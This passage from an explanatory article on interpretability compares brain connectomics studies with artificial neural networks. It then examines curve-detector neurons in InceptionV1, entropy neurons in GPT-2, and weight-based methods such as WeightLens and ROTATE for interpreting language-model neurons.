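All of these data come from one mouse, and the statistics treat pairs of neurons as independent although many pairs share a neuron. The wiring map is also incomplete. In the median fully proofread axon, the proofreaders could not follow 43% of the ends inside the volume to a natural stop. Missed synapses would put some true partners among the near misses, so the real preference for similar neurons may be stronger than the measured one. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* found the same preference in 706 connected pairs using different measures of similarity, but those pairs come from the same mouse.

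Ding and colleagues then looked for the rule in an artificial network, where they could also test whether it affects accuracy. They trained 1,000 units that feed back into one another to recognise handwritten digits, and counted two units as connected if the weight between them exceeded 0.01. Training increased the tendency of connected units to have similar activity, to about the level in the mouse. This is partly because a positive weight makes the receiving unit's activity rise with the sending unit's. But that does not explain why deleting connections between similar units reduced accuracy more than deleting random connections of the same strength.

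### The worm: a known wiring diagram and poor predictions

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists can identify each by name in every animal. They published most of its wiring diagram in 1986. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* argued in 2011 that a wiring diagram is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be sufficient.

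Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested how well the wiring diagram predicts neurons' effects on one another in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They engineered worms whose neurons respond to purple light and contain a calcium indicator. In 113 immobilised worms, they aimed a neuron-sized spot of light at one cell for up to half a second and recorded the other neurons, moving to another cell every 30 seconds. This method is close to steering in an artificial network, and it measures a neuron's effect on the other neurons.

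The atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of them (6%), the second neuron responded to stimulation of the first consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test. Directly connected pairs were more likely to pass than other pairs. Yet for a large fraction of directly connected pairs, the data supported the conclusion that stimulating the first neuron had no appreciable effect on the second.

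Comparing these responses with the number of synapses between two neurons would be unfair, because the responses also include signals that travel through other cells. The direct connection is only one route, like the one that path ablation isolates in a language model. The researchers therefore simulated the whole network, taking the strength of each connection from the wiring diagram and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene expression. They then stimulated each simulated neuron in turn.

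Pairs for which the simulation predicted large responses tended to have larger measured ones. Across all pairs, though, the best-fitting line between predicted and measured responses had an R² below zero, meaning it fit worse than guessing the average measured response for every pair. This was possible because the line had to pass through the origin.

One possible cause is that the wiring diagram leaves the strength and sign of a connection uncertain. For example, the neuron AFD can inhibit the neuron AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but its overall effect is excitatory because it also releases a neuropeptide, another kind of chemical signal. When Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths and signs to their own measurements, using only the connections in the diagram, agreement improved but remained poor.

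Some signals do not travel through those connections. Neurons can release neuropeptides into the surrounding fluid, which carries them to any cell with a matching receptor. The neuron RID has few outgoing connections, all weak, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. All three responded strongly when RID was stimulated. In mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, the responses shrank or disappeared. Gene expression supports the same explanation, because all three types make receptors for neuropeptides that RID produces. Wiring, stimulation or gene expression data alone would not have established this.

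A wider search found 53 pairs that had a functional connection in ordinary worms but not in the mutants. Predictions from anatomy fitted the mutants somewhat better than ordinary worms, though still poorly, so neuropeptides only partly explain why the predictions fail. Responses also varied between trials and between animals, perhaps with each worm's internal state or past experience. The simulation depends on assumptions about how fast neurons respond, and errors in those assumptions would make anatomy look less informative than it is. The engineered worms also moved much less than normal ones, so their signals may not be typical.

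Randi and colleagues predicted which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms. Synapse counts predicted this poorly, the simulation did somewhat better, and a model built from the measured responses did best. That model's lead depended partly on choosing which six neurons would drive its activity.

### Inferring function from the fly's wiring

Two studies of the fruit fly tried to make up for what a wiring diagram omits. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues modelled 64 cell types in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They took the connections from the wiring diagram and set the unknown properties of the cells and synapses by training the model to detect motion in videos. They did not fit the model to recordings from flies.

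The responses of the trained model's neurons agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. This is strong evidence that wiring can predict activity when researchers also know what the circuit is for. The agreement does not give an error rate for the whole model, and in a less-studied circuit most cell types would have no measurements to compare with. The method also requires a task to train the model on. Biologists had known for decades that these cells detect motion, but for much of the brain no one could specify a training objective with the same confidence.

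Yin and Cardona (2026), in *Neural circuit function inference with LLMs*, used a language model to infer a cell type's function from its wiring and the published functions of connected cells. The adult fly brain has about 9,000 cell types, but their automated literature search found usable descriptions for only 411. To infer the function of another type, they gave the model a list of its direct partners, the known functions of cells upstream and downstream, and the strength of the paths between them.

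The strength of a path was calculated by multiplying the shares of input along it. If cell A supplies 20% of B's input and B supplies 30% of C's, the path from A to C has a strength of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Each inhibitory connection reverses the sign. The prompt left out any known function of the cell type, and the model's reply described what the cell probably computes and which connections support that conclusion.

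Yin and Cardona compared the inferred and published descriptions of 488 cell types with known functions. They used a second model to turn each description into a vector, and measured how similar two descriptions were by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. An inferred description was typically more similar to the published description of the same cell type than to those of other types, with a median gap of 0.088.

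The paper gives no error rate, and it is hard to tell from this gap how often the inferences are right. In one control experiment, a largely correct description of T4a, a well-studied motion detector, scored 0.55. A vague description of CB0499, which helps the fly extend its mouthparts to feed, scored 0.40 although it never mentioned feeding. The paper acknowledges that a high score may mean that two descriptions share a general subject, not that they describe the same function, and it calls for experts to judge the descriptions directly.

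The language model might have memorized papers about these cells during training, so as a control the researchers replaced every cell type's name with a dummy name. The scores changed little. When they instead kept the name of the cell in question but disguised the other cells' names and removed their known functions, 77% of the scores fell. The model therefore relied mostly on what biologists already knew about the surrounding cells, and used the wiring mainly to identify which of those facts were relevant.

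A stricter test compares predictions with results published later. Yin and Cardona found one suitable paper, which appeared a day after they generated their first set of predictions. It reported that a visual neuron, LoVPN, responds more strongly to light when the fly loses its antennae, and that a cell carrying signals from the antennae connects directly to LoVPN. Their system had inferred that LoVPN responds to objects only when input from other senses is low, and that the same cell inhibits it. The match is impressive, but one case cannot show how many of the other 9,000 descriptions experiments would confirm.

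### How far the comparison with artificial networks goes

These experiments measure things that have rough counterparts in an artificial network:

| In a brain | In an artificial network | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Activity during stimuli | Activation profile | Calcium imaging is indirect and noisy, while activations are exact |
| Synapses | Weights | The number and size of synapses only suggest strength, while a weight gives both strength and sign |
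| Stimulating or silencing a cell | Steering or ablation | A brain's response varies between trials, while a network's can be repeated |
| Shape of axons and dendrites | None in a transformer | Shape limits which cells can meet, while every neuron in a layer can read the whole residual stream |
| Gene expression | No clear counterpart | Genes help to reveal a connection's sign and signals that bypass synapses, while no such signals exist in a network |

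Weights correspond to synapses less closely than they appear to. A synapse joins two particular neurons, but a transformer neuron reads from the residual stream, where the contributions of all earlier components are added together. A researcher can get something like a synapse by taking the dot product of one neuron's writing weights with a later neuron's reading weights. If the writing weights are (0.6, 0.8) and the reading weights are (1, 0), the result is 0.6. This ignores normalisation and any changes that components in between make to the signal, much as a synapse count ignores the indirect routes through a worm's nervous system.

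Neuroscientists need gene expression data partly because the wiring diagram doesn't fully describe how brain cells affect one another. Artificial neural networks have no counterpart to gene expression, but this matters less for that purpose because the weights specify how units affect one another. Genes also sort brain cells into types that researchers can recognise in any animal, and this use is harder to replace. The neurons in a transformer layer all have the same activation function and differ only in their weights, so there is no separate property by which to sort them into types.

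The greatest advantage of artificial networks over brains is how accessible they are to researchers. Researchers can record and silence any neuron, as Olah describes. They can also know every example the network saw in training and the procedure that set its weights, as Barrett, Morcos and Macke point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018). They don't have to match cells or proofread axons. Barrett and colleagues add that, despite this access, it has remained difficult to explain how and why such networks work.

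### Neuroscience methods on a fully known chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether complete access to a system is enough to understand it. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip used in early Apple and Commodore computers. Engineers understand it completely, and enthusiasts had already reconstructed its wiring from microscope images. Jonas and Kording simulated all 3,510 transistors while the chip ran the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They treated the transistors as neurons and the games as behaviours, and applied standard neuroscience methods to the data.

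The researchers found plenty of structure with these methods. When they disabled one transistor at a time, losing some transistors stopped every game, losing others made no difference, and losing a few stopped only one game. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the pixel the chip had most recently drawn, as a visual neuron's might. An algorithm that grouped transistors by their connections found distinct types. Another algorithm reduced the whole chip's activity to a few patterns, some of which followed the chip's clock and its signals for reading and writing memory.

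These analyses did not explain how the chip works. An engineer would describe how it fetches an instruction, holds numbers in registers (small stores for values in use) and sends them to circuits that add or compare them, but the analyses did not recover this organisation. Some findings were also misleading, even though the measurements were correct. A transistor whose loss stops only *Donkey Kong* looks specialised for that game, but it may be part of a general circuit, such as an adder, that the other games did not depend on in the same way.

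One objection is that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. A chip has few kinds of part and little redundancy, so losing one transistor can stop the whole chip from working. Jonas and Kording acknowledged the differences, but argued that methods meant for something as complicated as a brain ought to work on a simpler system. The objection is stronger for artificial networks. Barrett and colleagues cite studies that removed more than 85% of a network's parameters with little loss of performance, so ablating parts of a network has very different effects from ablating transistors.

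The choice of behaviours also made the task harder, because a video game uses most of the chip's functions at once. Someone who could load any program might start with one that adds two numbers, then change one digit at a time and see which transistors respond. Researchers studying a language model can similarly write inputs that differ in a single word. But to choose informative inputs, they need some idea of what the network might be computing, and more recordings will not necessarily give them one.

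Jonas and Kording also recommended testing methods on systems whose workings are already known, because the explanations can't be checked otherwise. This is rarely possible with trained language models, because no engineer decided what each neuron should do. The hand-written neurons in *Kolpona* are an exception because their designers know what each one is for, so researchers could use them to check whether a method explains neurons correctly.

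## Two artificial neurons explained by all three kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied a few neurons in trained networks closely enough to compare what activates them, what their weights compute and how they affect the network's behaviour. Curve detectors in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 attracted attention because of the images that activate them, and entropy neurons in language models because their weights seemed to do almost nothing.

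### Curve detectors in photographs

InceptionV1 was trained only to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Even so, *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) argues that ten neurons in an early layer, 3b, detect curves, each at its own preferred orientation. The network applies a neuron's weights at every position in the image, so the neuron has one activation for each patch.

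Some of the evidence comes from feature visualization, in which a computer adjusts an image's pixels step by step to maximize a neuron's activation. For these neurons the result was always a curve, even when the procedure also favoured varied images. A neuron that responded about equally to curves and to fur, for example, should have produced both. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) adds that everything in the finished image is there because it raised the activation. This counts against the possibility that the neuron responds to something that merely accompanies curves in photographs.

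However, an image built to maximize a neuron's activation shows little about its ordinary activations, and the neuron might also respond weakly to something else. The team therefore examined one neuron, 3b:379, across its whole range on ImageNet. Its weighted sum averages about −200, and the neuron is active in only 11% of cases. Stronger activations are exponentially rarer. The strongest came from curves like the one in the feature visualization, and weak ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Sums near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative sums from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

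Many of the images that activate the neuron most strongly show clocks, so the team tested whether it was a clock detector. They split the neuron's weighted sum into the contributions from each neuron in the previous layer, where each contribution is an activation multiplied by a weight. They then used feature visualization to turn the whole set of contributions into pictures, which showed that the activations came from the curves in the images.

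Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. He labelled each one as a curve, an imperfect curve, an opposing curve or unrelated, and the labels separated clearly by activation. Some images he had labelled unrelated still activated the neuron. When the team visualised how earlier neurons contributed to these activations, many of the images turned out to contain faint curves, which Cammarata had found hard to judge because staring at so many curves gave him afterimages. These visualisations are weaker evidence than the labels because they are made from the preferred images of earlier neurons, many of which detect lines and curves, so they are likely to look curved whatever the photograph contains.

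Strong activations are so rare that, by these labels, most curves in the dataset barely activate the neuron or do not activate it at all. The team therefore weighted each activation by its size, to estimate how much it contributes to the neuron's total output. If a neuron has an activation of 1 on ninety images and 50 on ten, the ten supply 500 of the total 590, or 85%. For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves supply 55% of the total. The team suspects that labelling errors and noisy images explain the rest, but the labels alone do not rule out a second, weaker function.

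### Drawn curves and angles

Neuroscientists often describe a visual cell by its tuning curve, a graph of how its response changes as one property of the stimulus changes. Cammarata and colleagues made tuning curves for the ten neurons by rotating photographs that activated them. Each neuron's activation rose and fell smoothly around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron became inactive, the next became active. This pattern would be unlikely if the neurons detected unrelated things that all happened to be curved.

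Photographs are not labelled with the radius or orientation of the curves in them, so the team also drew curves and varied both. Some of these drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour of a drawing, or filling in the shape, made little difference. The neuron's response therefore does not depend on the texture, lighting or subject of a photograph.

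The neurons tolerate a wide range of radii and respond somewhat even to straight edges at the right orientation, so they might detect any shape that points the right way. To test this, the team drew angles, each made of two straight lines. The neuron responded when either line matched the tangent of its preferred curve, and most strongly when both did, which is when the angle most resembles the curve. The team then rounded the angles in stages until they became curves, and the peak activation increased at every stage.

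The drawings also revealed behaviour that the phrase "curve detector" doesn't describe. Barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The neurons also respond to short lines perpendicular to the curve, an effect the team calls combing. Combing may reflect the training images, since wheels have spokes and clock faces have marks around the rim, or it may be a side effect of how earlier layers build line detectors. The team favours neither explanation.

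The ten neurons' tuning curves leave two large gaps in the range of orientations they cover. Other neurons, which respond to curves at two different orientations, help fill these gaps. Researchers have since extracted learned features from the same part of the network and found curve detectors that the original family lacks.

### From the weights to a rebuilt detector

InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so each neuron takes its input directly from the previous layer. A weight therefore connects two particular neurons, much as a synapse does. The curve detectors in layer 3b take input mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. Because position in the image matters, the connection between two neurons is a 5×5 grid of weights, one for each relative position.

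Olah and colleagues found that when the earlier and later neurons prefer similar orientations, the weights between them are strongly positive along the shape of the curve and small or negative around it. Suppose such a grid of weights has a 2 at five positions along an arc and −1 at the other twenty. If the earlier neuron has an activation of 1 at all five positions on the arc, it adds 10 to the later neuron's weighted sum. Activations of 1 at five positions off the arc would subtract 5. The later neuron therefore becomes active only when small pieces of curve line up into a larger one.

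The weights from earlier neurons that prefer the opposite orientation are negative along the arc. This explains why opposing curves produced the most negative sums in photographs. It probably also explains why the curve detectors in 3b do not respond to curves facing the opposite way, although the earlier curve detectors respond to them faintly.

The weights can also be checked for hidden functions. If a curve detector also responded to some rare object, it would need weights that detect that object, even if no one had found a photograph of it. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of such weights, but they do not understand the role of many smaller ones. The grids are also slightly simplified. Each connection in this part of InceptionV1 passes through two sets of weights, and the team multiplied them together and ignored the ReLU in between. Voss and colleagues took a similar shortcut across layers,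 which hid the influence of certain texture detectors.

The neurons in the next layer that rely on curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces. This makes it unlikely that the curve detectors respond to curves by accident while the network uses them for something else.

If the team understood the algorithm, they should have been able to write it themselves. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a network whose weights they set by hand to combine edges into lines, lines into simple curves and simple curves into full ones. The network has about 50,000 parameters, but the team needed to work out far fewer because each detector is a rotated copy of the others.

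The team compared the handmade neurons with the originals on drawn curves and found similar responses across a range of radii and orientations. The handmade neurons were less tolerant of different colours and textures, so the reconstruction captures how the network detects a curve's shape but not everything that makes the detectors work on photographs. It shows that the method the team inferred from the weights can detect curves in practice, but it does not prove that InceptionV1 uses exactly the same method, since networks with different weights can respond alike.

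### Ten detectors or one continuous feature

Olah and colleagues saw curve detectors in several other image networks, though they called this evidence anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applied the drawn-curve test to learned features in vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. For each angle, it plots a feature's highest activation across all patches and curvatures. This shows which angles can activate the feature, but not how much its response depends on curvature.

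*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) returns to InceptionV1 and questions whether a single neuron is the right thing to explain. Each curve detector covers a narrow range of orientations, as does each curve feature from a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for extracting learned features. The paper instead extracts blocks of several numbers that become active together, and one block covers every orientation.

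This could be a simpler description because two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, locate a point on a circle that specifies any orientation θ exactly, and they change smoothly as a curve rotates. A neuron that responds only near θ = 90° covers one stretch of that circle. The block also contains faster-varying patterns such as cos 2θ, which has the same value at θ and θ + 180°. According to *Structuring Sparsity*, some families of curve neurons that respond equally to opposite orientations read this pattern.

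This is consistent with the evidence from 2020. A neuron that reads one stretch of a circle will still respond to curves at one orientation, and its tuning curve and weights will look as Cammarata and colleagues described. Their tests compared the hypothesis that a neuron detects curves with alternatives, such as that it detects clocks. They did not compare it with the hypothesis that the ten neurons are parts of a single representation, because the two hypotheses predict nearly the same results for any one neuron.

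### The entropy neuron's puzzling weights

Gurnee and colleagues started from the weights when they discovered neuron 945 in GPT-2's last layer, which makes the model's predictions less certain. Weight decay penalises large weights, so they reasoned that a neuron that keeps them is probably important. When they looked through the neurons with the largest weights, most were uninteresting and were active mainly on the marker at the start of the text, but the fifteenth was neuron 945.

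The team measured a neuron's direct influence by the variance of the changes it makes to the token scores, since changing every score equally has no effect on the probabilities. Neuron 945 had the lowest variance of any neuron in the model. It is also in the last layer, so no later neurons or attention heads can use its output. The neuron appeared to do nothing, yet training had kept its weights large despite the penalty on large weights.

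That left the final normalisation, and Gurnee and colleagues proposed that the neuron acts through it by lengthening the residual stream.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for directions in which such a neuron could write without changing the scores in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. These directions make up the null space of W_U, the set of vectors that the matrix turns into zero. A singular value decomposition, W_U = UΣVᵀ, reveals directions that W_U turns into nearly zero. It divides the residual stream into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how strongly a vector of length one in that direction affects the scores overall.

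In GPT-2 Small, the stream has 768 such directions. The singular values drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th, so about a dozen directions have almost no effect on the scores. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions. Stolfo and colleagues find it striking that training preserves these directions, since the network could have used them to carry information about the next token.

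### How a longer vector flattens the prediction

Suppose the residual stream has three numbers and the normalisation divides the vector by its length. GPT-2's version subtracts the mean and divides by a standard deviation, but the effect is similar. The unembedding vectors are (0, 5, 0) for "cat", (5, 0, 0) for "dog" and (5, −2.5, 0) for "fish". Their third entries are all zero, so the third direction of the stream is the null space.

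Before the entropy neuron writes to the stream, the stream is (3, 4, 0), which has length √(9 + 16) = 5. Normalisation turns it into (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the three scores are 4, 3 and 1. The neuron then adds (0, 0, 12) to the stream. This does not directly affect any score, but it increases the stream's length to √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13. Normalisation now divides by 13 instead of 5, so every score shrinks to 5/13 of its previous value.

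| | Divisor | Scores (cat, dog, fish) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron inactive | 5 | 4, 3, 1 | 70.5%, 25.9%, 3.5% |
| Neuron active | 13 | 1.54, 1.15, 0.38 | 50.1%, 34.1%, 15.8% |
| Neuron active, divisor held at 5 | 5 | 4, 3, 1 | 70.5%, 25.9%, 3.5% |

The order of the tokens is unchanged, but the gaps between their scores are smaller, so softmax spreads the probability more evenly. The neuron's name comes from entropy, the usual measure of this spread:

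H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the tokens and p is each token's probability. In the example, entropy rises from 1.03 to 1.45 bits. The maximum for three tokens is 1.58 bits, when all are equally likely.

The neuron's large weights allow it to lengthen the stream substantially. A vector added at right angles to the rest of the stream lengthens it only slightly unless the vector is long. If the neuron had written (0, 0, 1), the length would have risen only from 5 to about 5.1, and the probabilities would hardly have changed.

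### Interventions on GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues fixed neuron 945's activation at high values, then did the same for 20 randomly chosen neurons from the last two layers. The divisor and the entropy rose more for neuron 945 than for the others. Making the model less certain improved its predictions when it had been overconfident and worsened them when it had been underconfident.

The team excluded neurons with very large weights from the random group, so weight size alone could explain the larger divisor. But it would not explain why the ranking barely changed, because a neuron with large weights that wrote in ordinary directions would reorder the tokens.

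The team also used the weights to find a second neuron, in the previous layer. Its writing weights point in nearly the opposite direction to those of neuron 945 (cosine −0.886). When the team fixed its activation at higher values, the divisor and the entropy fell. In the three-token example, this is like writing (0, 0, −12) to a stream of (3, 4, 12), which shortens it from 13 back to 5.

The same arithmetic may explain why raising neuron 945's activation occasionally made GPT-2 more certain. If the stream already contained −12 in the third direction, adding +12 would cancel it, which would shorten the stream and sharpen the prediction. Gurnee and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they warned that setting a neuron to chosen values does not prove that the model uses it to adjust its confidence on ordinary text.

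### Ablation with the normalisation held fixed

Stolfo and colleagues designed an ablation that could separate the two routes by which a last-layer neuron affects the output. They first replaced the neuron's activation with its mean:

x′ = x + (n̄ − n) w_out

where x is the final residual stream, n is the neuron's activation on the current input and n̄ is its average activation. They then measured how much the loss changed, where the loss is the penalty for giving a low probability to the true next token. The average size of this change is the neuron's total effect.

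They repeated the ablation but kept the normalisation's divisor at its original value. Any remaining change in the loss is the neuron's direct effect on the scores. The share of its effect that depends on the divisor is

1 − direct effect / total effect

In the three-token example, changing the activation while holding the divisor fixed has no effect on the scores, so the direct effect is zero and the share is 1. If a neuron had a total effect of 0.05 and a direct effect of 0.04, the share would be 0.2.

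The team ran this test on 25,600 tokens of web text with six entropy neurons and 100 randomly selected neurons in GPT-2 Small. Holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference for the random neurons but a substantial difference for the entropy neurons. In some entropy neurons, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total effect. If the direct and total effects had been equal in the entropy neurons, the proposed mechanism would have been wrong.

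This test also counts against Katz and Belinkov's earlier suggestion, which Stolfo and colleagues cite, that such neurons add a constant bias to the residual stream. Replacing an activation with its mean preserves any constant contribution, so the ablation would have changed nothing if that were all these neurons provided.

The neurons that wrote most strongly into the null space also had the effects that depended most on the divisor. This held in GPT-2 Small and in LLaMA2 7B, where the team defined the null space as the 40 directions with the smallest singular values. Ablating the entropy neurons in LLaMA2 changed the entropy of its predictions but rarely changed which token was most likely. The team reports broadly consistent results for GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B. These models all predate 2025 and are small by current standards.

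### Where each account is thinnest

The hypothesis about curve detectors came from their activations. Chris Olah noticed in 2018 that the detectors formed a family, and Cammarata and colleagues write that they understood the basics at first glance. The weights could have refuted the hypothesis. If the strongest positive weights had come from colour or fur detectors, the preferred images would have been misleading. Further work on the activations, especially with the hand-labelled photographs and the drawn angles, could also have refuted it.

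The hypothesis about the entropy neuron came from its weights and was tested mainly by measuring the neuron's effect. Its activation profile contributed little to the discovery, and no list of inputs would have suggested that the neuron works through normalisation. Even its writing weights were misleading on their own, because when read in the standard way, through the unembedding matrix, they suggested that the neuron did almost nothing.

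The evidence for curve detectors is weakest on behaviour, where the evidence for entropy neurons is strongest. Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments for curve detectors, four about activations and three about weights. None involves silencing a curve detector and measuring how InceptionV1's classifications change. The evidence for a curve detector's effect is that later neurons have suitable weights from it, but a later neuron may not depend on it much if other neurons carry the same information.

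The open question about entropy neurons is what activates them. Stolfo and colleagues report that these neurons lower the model's confidence when it continues a repeated passage, which would limit the loss if the text stopped repeating. This is only one setting, and a full account would also have to explain how the neurons' reading weights detect that the model should be less certain.

The curve neurons took much more work to investigate than the entropy neurons. Cammarata and colleagues expected to need a week to understand the curve family and spent months on it. They had to label images, write software to draw curves and angles, and trace connections through several layers, and much of this work applies only to curves. For entropy neurons, a computer can calculate the size of every neuron's weights and the share that falls in the null space, so Stolfo and colleagues could repeat the search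 in other models without designing new stimuli. People still had to work out why a neuron with no apparent influence might matter.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Cammarata and colleagues argue that if every way of examining a neuron leads to the same account, the account is unlikely to have missed anything important. This argument is stronger when the methods don't share weaknesses. Suppose a false account has a 30% chance of passing any one of three tests. It will pass all three about 3% of the time if the tests' weaknesses are unrelated (0.3³ = 0.027), but 30% of the time if they share a weakness that lets any false account that passes one test pass the others.

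Several of the tests on curve detectors depend on feature visualization. Interpreting the weights in 3b requires knowing what the earlier neurons detect, and much of that knowledge comes from feature visualization. The pictures that explain why a photograph activates a neuron also come from it. If the method tended to produce curves for some unrelated reason, all three lines of evidence would be affected. The responses to drawn curves and the measured behaviour of the handmade neurons do not depend on feature visualization, so they provide more independent support.

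The evidence on entropy neurons overlaps in a similar way. Their small direct influence on the scores and their position in the null space are not separate findings, because both come from the same two sets of weights. A vector that barely changes any score must lie mostly in directions with small singular values. The null space explains the original clue but does little to confirm that the neuron regulates confidence. The ablation with a fixed divisor is a much better check because it also depends on the neuron's activations on real text and on the resulting loss.

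Disagreement between methods can be as useful as agreement. In the layer after 3b, neuron 4a:406 responds to drawn curves like a detector of upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles, which the drawings alone don't explain. Photographs that activate it show the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, and Cammarata and colleagues concluded that it is better described as a detector of tilted circles.

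Neither of the main cases was chosen at random. Cammarata and colleagues chose curves partly because they are easy to draw and the neurons are only a few layers from the image, and Gurnee and colleagues passed over most of the neurons on their list. Other neurons may have no short description that all the evidence could support. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight represents 25 possible connections.

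## How far weights predict what activates a unit

Researchers could interpret the reading weights of InceptionV1's curve detectors because each weight applied to the output of an earlier neuron they already understood. A neuron in a language model reads from the residual stream instead, and nobody knows in advance what each entry of the stream represents. Researchers therefore interpret the neuron's weights by multiplying them by other vectors in the network whose meaning they know.

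### Turning reading weights into words

A transformer's embedding matrix has one vector for each token, and the model puts these vectors into the residual stream before the first layer. The dot product of a token's vector with a neuron's reading weights is the amount that token would add to the neuron's weighted sum. Vocabulary projection computes this dot product for every token and takes the highest-scoring tokens as a guess at what activates the neuron.

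The ReLU neuron from the first section has reading weights (1, 0) and a bias of −0.5. If the network uses the same vectors for incoming tokens as for predicted ones, "cat" (1, 1) and "dog" (1, −1) both score 1, so either token alone would give an activation of 0.5. The token "of" (−1, 0.5) scores −1 and would leave the neuron inactive. A researcher might guess that the neuron detects animals.

This way of interpreting weights comes largely from a 2021 proposal by Mor Geva and colleagues that transformer neurons work like key-value memories. A neuron's reading weights are the key, which matches some pattern in the text, and its writing weights are the value, which the neuron adds to the stream when the key matches. Geva's group showed in 2022 that a value often raises the scores of a few related tokens.

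Projection works best near the ends of the network. In the middle layers, attention heads and earlier neurons have added vectors to the stream that may not resemble any token. Researchers can instead take the dot product of an earlier unit's writing weights and a later unit's reading weights, which gives the strength of the direct connection between the two units. Anthropic's researchers call this product a virtual weight because the network stores only the two vectors. If researchers know what activates the earlier unit, they have a clue to what activates the later one.

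### Proposing tokens and checking them

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines token projection and direct connections in a method called WeightLens. It applies the method to transcoders, which are substitutes for a layer's neurons. A transcoder is trained to reproduce the layer's output using many more units, only a few of which are active at once.

WeightLens starts at the first layer and works upwards. For each unit, it projects the reading weights onto the token vectors and keeps the tokens with extreme scores as candidates (in GPT-2, those at least four standard deviations from the average). It then computes the unit's connections to all units in earlier layers, keeps the connections beyond three standard deviations, and adds the tokens that describe those connected units to the candidates. Finally, it runs the network on the candidates and discards any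 token that does not activate the unit.

The last step matters because the thresholds let through a lot of noise. If the scores were random and normally distributed, one or two of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would exceed four standard deviations, and about 20 connections in a transcoder layer of 16,000 units would exceed three. Running the network removes most of these false positives, but it means that WeightLens relies on recorded activations, though it needs no dataset.

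Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that for units that respond to particular tokens whatever the context, their descriptions are as good as or better than those of existing methods. Those methods show a language model the texts that activate a unit most and ask it what they have in common. But many units depend on context. A unit that responds to "bank" only after "river" would fail the check on "bank" alone and get no description. For these units the team built a second method, which uses activations on real text to find the attention heads and earlier tokens that contributed to the activation.

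In the stricter setting of *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), a language model has to work out what another network computes using only a text copy of that network's weights, without running the network.

### Separating the topics in one neuron

Polysemantic neurons pose a further problem, because their weights combine several topics and a single list of top tokens may show none of them clearly. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, an algorithm meant to separate these topics.

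The algorithm relies on kurtosis, a measure of how far a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values:

Kurt(z) = average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

Here z is a token's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. If one token out of ten scores 10 and the others 0, the kurtosis is 5.1. If five score 1 and five score −1, the kurtosis is −2. Avrahamy and colleagues checked this measure on neurons that earlier researchers had found to promote a single concept. The median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in one model and 95% in another.

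Starting from a neuron's weight vector w, ROTATE looks for a vector v of the same length that minimises

−λ log(1 + Kurt(z)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

where z now holds the dot products of v with every token's unembedding vector, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. The first part rewards vectors that single out a few tokens. The second keeps v close to w. Without it, the search could end at any vector that favours a few tokens, whatever the neuron does. After finding one vector, the algorithm masks the tokens with extreme scores, so the next search has to find different ones. It repeats this 50 times. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting vectors vocabulary channels. For one neuron in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model from 2024, one channel of the reading weights has the top tokens "ride", "riding" and "bike", and another has "donkey", "horse" and "mule".

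Most of a channel's top tokens rank low in the plain projection of the same neuron. In a check on 20 neurons, 97% of them were outside the first 200, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that the channels reveal tokens the plain projection misses. But tokens unrelated to the neuron would also rank near the middle on average, so support for the channels depends on how well they predict real activations.

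To test this, the team first had a language model describe each channel from its top 50 tokens and from texts that activated it, so the descriptions, unlike the search for channels, did not rely on weights alone. A language model then wrote 40 texts that fitted each description and 40 that did not, and the description passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the texts that fitted. In a second test, the team took texts that strongly activate a neuron and found the channel best aligned with the residual stream on each one. A language model judge had to pick that channel's description out of five, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

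| Model and layer | Descriptions passing: ROTATE | Best autoencoder baseline | Random | Texts matched: ROTATE | Best autoencoder baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% | 55% | 44% |
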